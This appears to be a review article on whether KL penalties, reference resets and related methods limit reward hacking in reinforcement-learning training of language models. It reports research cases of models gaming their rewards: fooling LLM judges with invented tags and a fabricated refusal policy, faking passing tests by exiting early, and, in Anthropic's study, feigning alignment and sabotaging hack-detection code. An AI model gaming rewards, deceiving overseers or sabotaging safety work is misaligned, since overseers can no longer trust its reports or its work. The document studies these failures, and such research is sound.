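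| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | LLM judge, 0.5B model | LLM judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, models learned to get high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model solved almost no problems by the end. The KL penalty prevented that collapse but did little for the smaller model. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by eight percentage points, so a penalty that helps against a bad reward can still do harm when the reward is good.

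Here too, the researchers set a penalty weight, 0.05, and did not report distances for these runs. The judge's correctness score was worth up to 2 points, enough to offset the penalty for a distance of 40 nats. The success against the judge therefore doesn't show that the model stayed close to its reference. The weight was also carried over from other experiments without tuning, and the figures for the larger model come from single runs.

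The two tests differ in the judge, the task, the scaling of rewards and the length of training, any of which might explain why the penalty worked in only one of them. One plausible reason is that the original model is very unlikely to produce strings of brackets and made-up tags, so the penalty for them is large, while it would be smaller for a hack in fluent, ordinary prose.

### When the gold judge can be fooled

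Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reasoned before scoring, using the gold judge's reasoning as examples. Policies trained against these judges earned very high gold scores. But when the researchers read 100 of the Llama policy's answers, they found that it consistently used the same trick.

When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a rule against writing essays. It then printed a fake end-of-answer marker, praised its own refusal and invented a detailed policy that prohibited this exact request. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

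Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs, so the trick isn't evidence about whether reward hacking occurs in models held near their reference. But it weakens the evidence from any experiment in which a language model supplies the gold reward, because a rising gold score may only mean that the policy has learned to fool both judges. A drop in the gold score is still a clear warning of reward hacking.

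### Resetting the reference

Ackermann and colleagues found that replacing the reference policy during training often helped, although one would expect it to make hacking worse because the penalty no longer counts earlier drift. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts with a KL penalty and made the current model the new reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often a stronger reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a human one, with penalty weights chosen by search.

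| Model | Before reinforcement learning | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, the researchers also measured the KL divergence from the original model. Resets gave a better relationship between KL divergence and gold reward than any fixed weight they tried.

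In theory, resetting the reference should have the same effect as lowering the weight. If training reaches the optimum each time, k rounds with a weight of β, with a reset after each, lead to the same policy as one round with a weight of β/k. Five rounds at 0.3 should therefore match one round at 0.06. When these two weights were compared, the proxy rewards were similar at about the expected point, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering the weight gradually without replacing the reference helped less.

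Ackermann and colleagues think the path matters because some high rewards are "sharp", meaning a small change to the model's weights changes the reward a lot. They argue that the reward model is often wrong at these sharp peaks. Just after each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. With further training, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The next round then started where the reward was more trustworthy.

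That is good evidence that resets can improve the average quality of summaries, but it isn't evidence that they are safe, because the gold model did not measure rare, harmful behavior.

### Limiting the gradient instead of the distance

Gradient regularization aims for flat regions directly. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the reward. Each training step works as follows:

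1. Compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the model's weights.
2. Shift the weights slightly in that direction and compute the gradient again, using the same answers.
3. Use the difference between the two gradients to steer the update away from regions where the gradient is large.

In the math tests above, gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every column. It also did better on general instructions, where the proxy reward came from a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the results. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, won 44.2 percent of comparisons without regularization, 49.2 percent with resets, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 59.2 percent with gradient regularization. The researchers tuned each kind of regularization and stopped the runs early based on their win rates, so this test compares the runs at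 their best and doesn't show which method would stay effective longest.

The results suggest that distance is only a rough guide to where a reward model can be trusted. Sharpness is also an imperfect guide. The method's theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may lead a policy toward a flat reward error. A checker that accepts every program that gives the right output on three known inputs has such an error, because many different programs can exploit it.

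### A collapse in a few tokens

*Don't Peek at the Answer* provides the clearest report of failure at a low measured KL divergence. Its models wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 math problems and earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, with a KL penalty weight of 0.005.

Accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the models began to give the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum score for agreement. Accuracy fell almost to zero, yet the KL divergence stayed low. When the researchers measured the final answer separately from the reasoning before it, the divergence rose sharply on the answer and much more slowly on the reasoning.

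A model can look almost unchanged on a graph of average KL even when every answer it gives is wrong. Suppose that after typical reasoning, the original model would write a particular irrelevant answer once in a million times. A policy that reasons as before but always writes that answer is 13.8 nats away from the original. Averaged over a 1,000-token solution, that is only 0.014 nats per token. The graph of the collapse shows the KL penalty after multiplication by its weight of 0.005, which reduces this to 0.00007. The penalty for the whole solution would be about 0.07, far too little to outweigh rewards that GRPO scales to a standard deviation of 1.

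A tighter limit on the whole solution might have prevented the collapse, so this experiment combines a concentrated change with a weak penalty. It is a strong reason to measure the answer's divergence separately.

The collapse also reinforces itself. Once an answer becomes common, it wins more votes, and rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on others because the same weights produce all the answers. When all eight solutions agree, they earn the same reward, so the reward no longer changes the model. A 14-billion-parameter model avoided the immediate collapse but still deteriorated late in training.

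The researchers remedied this by preventing the reward from directly changing the probabilities of the answer tokens, so the model could increase its reward only by changing its reasoning. Training was also stable when those tokens received a quarter of the usual reward signal, but half the signal led to gradual decline and three quarters to rapid collapse.

### Inherited, suppressed and amplified hacks

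A reference model may already produce some hacks. The exact optimum under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, so the trained model should produce those hacks at the same rate relative to other answers with the same reward. In some experiments training only preserves the hacks, but in others it amplifies them.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied the disagreement in a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with 101,706 parameters multiplied pairs of single digits. For each of the 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs, every problem had its own accepted wrong answer. In others, groups of problems shared one, up to a single wrong answer for all 64. The checker's error rate was the same in each case.

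| Model | Wrong answers among accepted ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, each problem has its own wrong answer | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, all problems share one wrong answer | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Training suppressed the hacks that worked on only one problem. The rise to 16.0 percent is within the margin of error, and one bad run accounts for much of it. But at triple the learning rate, the rate of the shared hack rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, and with GRPO it rose by 66 points.

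The explanation is again that all problems share the same weights. If the model sometimes answers 99, training on a problem that accepts 99 makes that answer more likely on that problem and on others, while training on a problem that rejects it makes it less likely. In a simplified analysis, a wrong answer becomes more likely if the share of problems that accept it is higher than the model's current pass rate, with more weight given to problems where the model tends to give that answer. A hack can therefore become more common early in training, when the pass rate is low, and less common later. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

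They then added a KL penalty in the setting where each problem had its own wrong answer. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 returned the proportion of hacks to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The researchers varied the weight, but a weight of 0.3 also keeps the model close to the base model. With rewards of 0 or 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/0.3), or 28, times as likely at the exact optimum, so the KL divergence is at most 3.3 nats. The model kept its hacks because it stayed close. A strong penalty also leaves more probability on answers the checker rejects.

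A penalty of this kind would help if training without it made the hacks more common than in the base model. Designers therefore need to know which wrong answers the model already gives that the checker accepts, and on how many problems. In another test, Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. Accuracy reached 98.7 percent when the repair removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and 90.9 percent when it removed scattered errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

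The experiment has 100 possible answers, and the researchers planted the hacks, so it tests a mechanism and does not predict how large models will behave. The mechanism might explain why the studies conflict, because exploiting a flaw in one task's tests works only on that task, while editing the test file works on every task. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on the models in those studies.

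### What distance and the checker can't reveal

Suppose a checker accepts two programs, A and B, but only one is correct. Training should favor the correct one. But the checker's rewards don't depend on which program is correct, so the rewards, gradients and probabilities recorded during training wouldn't either. Any rule that uses only this record must therefore treat each program the same way whether or not it is correct.

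*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) turns this argument into a proof. No method that uses only the checker's feedback and the policy itself can reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers under every possible assignment of right and wrong to the answers. A KL penalty is such a method, since it depends on how likely each program is under the base policy and not on whether the program is correct.

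The proof covers cases in which the base policy's common answers are wrong and its rare ones are right. The argument for staying close to the reference depends on the opposite being true, so the proof doesn't refute it, but it does show that all of the protection comes from the reference being good.

When the reference already hacks often, even a very small budget does not prevent hacking. Moya and colleagues asked Qwen2-0.5B to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent answers that the checker rejects. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent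 were correct.

The main results don't include the KL divergence for this run, but we can calculate the minimum. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the mixture, a policy could reach those percentages with a KL divergence of only 1.1 nats. The exact optimum under a KL penalty would have kept correct answers and hacks equally common, but GRPO moved nearly all the probability to the hacks, perhaps because copying a hint is easier to learn than applying the rules.

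Gradient regularization also had trouble with accepted errors. Moya and colleagues found that it let the probability of hacks increase in a simpler simulated task with a neural network policy. Their own method uses audits that show whether some accepted answers are correct. It calculates a change to the weights that would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes the part that would affect the total acceptance rate. Since every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, the remaining change replaces hacks with correct answers.

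On the digit task, this method got 97.2 percent of answers right when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. Missing audits and wrong labels can weaken the correction, and the method's guarantee holds only if the audits cover every hack the policy might produce.

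## What does the constraint cost, and do developers still use it?

Limiting how far a model can move from its base policy suppresses rare good behavior along with rare bad behavior. This matters little if the model only has to match competent people. If it is meant to solve problems that people hardly ever solve, the limit can remove most of its value. Many developers of reasoning models now use a very weak KL penalty or none.

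### The price of a one-in-a-million success

Suppose the base policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and the developers want the trained policy to solve it half the time. The cheapest way is to make every successful answer more likely by the same factor and scale everything else down evenly. This costs

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999999) = 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats.

Real training usually uses more nats, because it also changes behavior unrelated to success. The calculation is the same if the rare outcome is a disaster, so a budget of 6.2 nats also lets a policy raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one half.

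| Base policy succeeds | KL to succeed half the time | KL to succeed 99% of the time | Probability ratio to succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 1.6 nats | 4.5 nats | 50 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 3.9 nats | 9.1 nats | 5,000 |
| 1 time in a million | 6.2 nats | 13.6 nats | 500,000 |
| 1 time in a billion | 9.7 nats | 20.5 nats | 500 million |

A cap on the probability ratio reduces capability much more. With a cap of 100, the one-in-a-million success can happen at most once in 10,000 attempts. But a cap can allow a success while keeping rarer harms unlikely. A cap of 500,000 allows the success half the time but holds a one-in-a-billion disaster to one in 2,000, far below what a limit of 6.2 nats allows. Neither limit helps if the success and the disaster are equally rare.

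The proxy determines how a policy uses its 6.2 nats of divergence from the base policy, and divergence used for one change isn't available for another. If a checker accepts both a real solution and a hack that is equally rare in the base policy, the best policy under a KL penalty produces them equally often. For a very capable system, the constraint therefore works only if good solutions are more common than bad ones in the base policy, or if the proxy scores the good ones higher.

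Both conditions are harder to meet as the work moves beyond what people can do. If a project needs ten independent ideas and the base policy produces each one once in a thousand attempts, it completes the project once in 10³⁰ attempts. Raising that rate to one half takes about 34 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. If the demonstrators could never have completed the project, no finite KL budget measured from their behavior would allow it.

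Developers can sometimes improve the base model instead of allowing more divergence from it. If people check a new solution and add it to the demonstrations, raising its rate in the base model from one in a million to one in 100, the KL divergence needed to use it half the time falls from 6.2 to 1.6 nats. This is slow and requires people who can recognize a good solution.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, chose not to keep its model's reasoning close to human reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a widely copied reasoning model, argues that a model trained to replicate human thinking is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". So for a first version, R1-Zero, the developers skipped fine-tuning on human answers and went straight to reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME, a US high-school math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard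 to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly.

### Training needs to see a success

A large budget does not help if the model never succeeds during training. GRPO, which DeepSeek used, reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails.

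Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes reinforcement learning needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually clears an obstacle. Occasionally, only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, switching is more likely to work than trying it again. They controlled how often the training puzzles showed this switch, then applied GRPO without a KL penalty.

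When the games showed the switch in one of 23 such decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups learned it. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning it. When the researchers gave the one-in-232 case four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted.

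The R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and a group of 16 answers per question. If the model had started with a one-in-a-million chance of success per answer on every question, only about five of the 333,000 groups would have contained a success. That is below the threshold of 35, but the comparison is rough because the threshold comes from tiny models and shifts with the learning rate and model size. It still suggests that sampling can limit a model before a KL budget does.

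The same limit applies to hacks, but it is less reassuring there. In most runs, the models learned to switch for all nine tested obstacles or for none, because they learned a general habit of trying the other tool. In one run, the model learned to use the other tool on an obstacle where it had never tried that tool during reinforcement learning. A hack that works on many tasks could likewise spread to tasks where the model had never used it.

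### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's occasional successes more frequent, a moderate KL budget sacrifices little performance. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

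Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2 percent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@256 is over 99 percent. If training produces a model that always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, both figures become 60 percent. The trained model is far more useful even though it can solve fewer of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found that in math, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

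Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over many attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. For 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which is further evidence that training had mostly selected from behavior the base model already had.

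To always solve a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts, a trained model must have a KL divergence from the base model of at least 5.5 nats. On this evidence, a limit of about 10 nats per answer could allow much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, although a model in training may drift much farther than it needs to. The same limit would also allow a model to always use a hack that the base model uses once in 256 attempts.

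Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, confirmed the main finding for ordinary training. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, such training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds in which they used up to 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on teacher solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, and returned to reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

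The new solutions came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds them on its own. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, expands what a model can solve. Safety then depends on whether the teacher is trustworthy, because the student's new base policy includes the teacher's habits.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, is a more direct reply. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, using a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference model. The trained model solved some problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. They argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon. The puzzle experiments support this, since some behavior that training seemed unable to discover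 appeared with more training.

Sharpening describes many training runs of 2025, but reinforcement learning is not limited to it. *ProRL* also shows that a model trained with a KL penalty throughout can still move well beyond its starting point if its developers keep resetting the reference model.

### What developers report

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the penalty's weight was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the whole R1-Zero run. They explain this in terms of learning rather than safety, saying that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps and that they replace the reference to balance exploration with stable training.

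DeepSeek's developers also object to penalizing total distance, which is the quantity that matters for a safety guarantee. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method behind much of RLHF, a penalty on each token adds up over the answer. The developers say this may discourage long answers, and they wanted the model to reason at length. A common form of GRPO instead averages the penalty over the tokens. With a weight of 0.001, a 10,000-token answer that is 1,000 nats from the reference then incurs a penalty of 0.0001. Rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 1, so this penalty puts practically no limit on the answer's total distance.

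ByteDance and its academic partners dropped the KL penalty in *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe that other developers have widely adopted. They argue that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its initial distribution. This is a reason to expect the penalty to limit learning, but it doesn't show that moving far is safe. To protect against reward hacking, they reward correct final answers instead of using a learned reward model. Their recipe reached 50 percent on AIME, compared with 30 percent for their first GRPO run, but the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

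*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, follows *DAPO* in leaving out the penalty. The French company Mistral also left it out for its first reasoning model. Its report, *Magistral* (2025), explains that the model diverged substantially even with a penalty, and that keeping a reference model wasn't worth the computation. Ackermann and colleagues list the Chinese model GLM-4.5 and the open American model Olmo 3 among the models whose developers dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They warn that leaving it out is riskier when a reward model or an LLM judge supplies the score.

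Smaller teams may drop the constraint because they lack the memory for it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and math problems, was trained without the reference model because two high-end GPUs could not hold both at once.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* that if a program can check an answer's correctness and length directly, unfamiliar answers don't make the reward unreliable the way they do in RLHF, and the penalty may do nothing but slow learning. This is convincing for a math problem with a known numerical answer, provided the designers care only about the answer. It is much less convincing for software, where code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

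DeepSeek's later practice is between these positions. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its developers kept a KL penalty but corrected how they estimated it, because the usual estimate could produce very large, noisy updates when the new model gave a token a much lower probability than the reference model did. They found that the best penalty weight depends on the subject, and that for math a weak penalty or none could give better results. The same training stage also covered general tasks scored by a reward model, where a penalty has a clearer purpose.

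Other developers keep a penalty because it helps the model learn. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses a small penalty that fades over time. Without it, the variety of one model's outputs collapsed within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) tested GRPO with and without a KL term on a toy task. A small network had to output seven symbols in the right order and was rewarded only for a perfect sequence. Removing the term raised the share of wrong sequences from 14.5 to 66.6 percent. The term penalized distance from a recent version of the network itself, so the result is evidence that this kind of penalty stabilizes training, but not that a penalty for distance from a fixed model does.

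By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it did not preserve the base model's range of solutions. They tested only one weight. Together, these results don't support a general claim that the penalty reduces or increases capability. The effect depends on the task, the reward and what the penalty measures distance from.

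Resetting the reference is easier to justify when the reward changes too. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that an earlier DeepSeek project, DeepSeekMath, reset its reference when it retrained its reward model. If the new reward model was trained on answers from the latest language model, it makes sense to use that language model as the new reference. This reasoning doesn't apply to resets made on a fixed schedule with the same reward.

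Most methods that drop the KL term still limit training through clipping, which stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it exceeds a set multiple of its value when the model generated the answer. *DAPO* sets this multiple at 1.28. Clipping limits the change in each round but not the total change, because each new round of answers starts from the updated model and the increases compound. At *DAPO*'s limit, a token with a probability of one in a million could become almost certain after 56 rounds.

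All this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. *DAPO* criticizes OpenAI for concealing key training details in its account of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no KL weight or reset schedule for their current flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies train their strongest systems under any distance limit.

### Staying close without a penalty

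Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on language models and a robot policy. When both methods performed similarly on a new task, reinforcement learning had damaged the models' earlier abilities less. A model's KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot.

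Their explanation is that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, starts from what the model already does and makes successful answers more common and the others rarer. In the ideal case, with rewards of 0 or 1, the result is the base policy restricted to successful answers. Of all the policies that always succeed, this is the closest to the base. Supervised training pulls the model toward whatever answers the dataset contains, however unusual they are for that model.

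In a small test with images of digits, the researchers counted any even digit as a correct label for an even number, and any odd digit for an odd one. When they chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on how far training moves the network's predictions than on the training method.

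This tendency does not guarantee safety, because the closest policy that always earns the reward may be one that hacks. Suppose a base model exploits a flaw in the tests once in 100 attempts and solves the task properly once in 10,000. Always hacking is 4.6 nats from the base model and always solving the task is 9.2 nats away, so a preference for nearby solutions favors the hack.

"Close" is also relative here, because the study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Nothing in the method stops a long run from taking the model far from where it started, as DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral report. A model that keeps its average skill on other tasks could still pick up a rare and harmful new habit.

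### Reward hacking in production training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what a model learns when it succeeds at hacking. They first told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through additional training documents or instructions in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude models, choosing ones they knew to be vulnerable. One hack ended the program early with a signal that normally means success, so the tests appeared to pass.

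After the model learned to hack, it also behaved worse on tasks unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12 percent of cases. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but misaligned behavior persisted in tasks where it acted as an agent.

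The automatic checkers in these environments gave full marks to programs that didn't do the job. People who argue for dropping the KL penalty tend to leave out this situation. A penalty would have had its own difficulties. The researchers had deliberately made the model familiar with the hacks, and familiar behavior adds little to the penalty. Developers also normally compute the penalty on training prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how a model has changed on other tasks, such as safety research.

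MacDiarmid and colleagues highlight three effective remedies, none of which limits how far the model can move from the original. Developers can prevent the hacking itself, for example by fixing the environments or penalizing hacks that they detect. They can make safety training more varied, so that it covers agentic tasks as well as chat. Or they can tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. With this technique, the model still hacked in more than 99 percent of cases, but misaligned behavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers attribute this drop to the instruction breaking the association between hacking and behaving badly in general. Because the hacking continues, developers who want programs that work still have to fix the tests.
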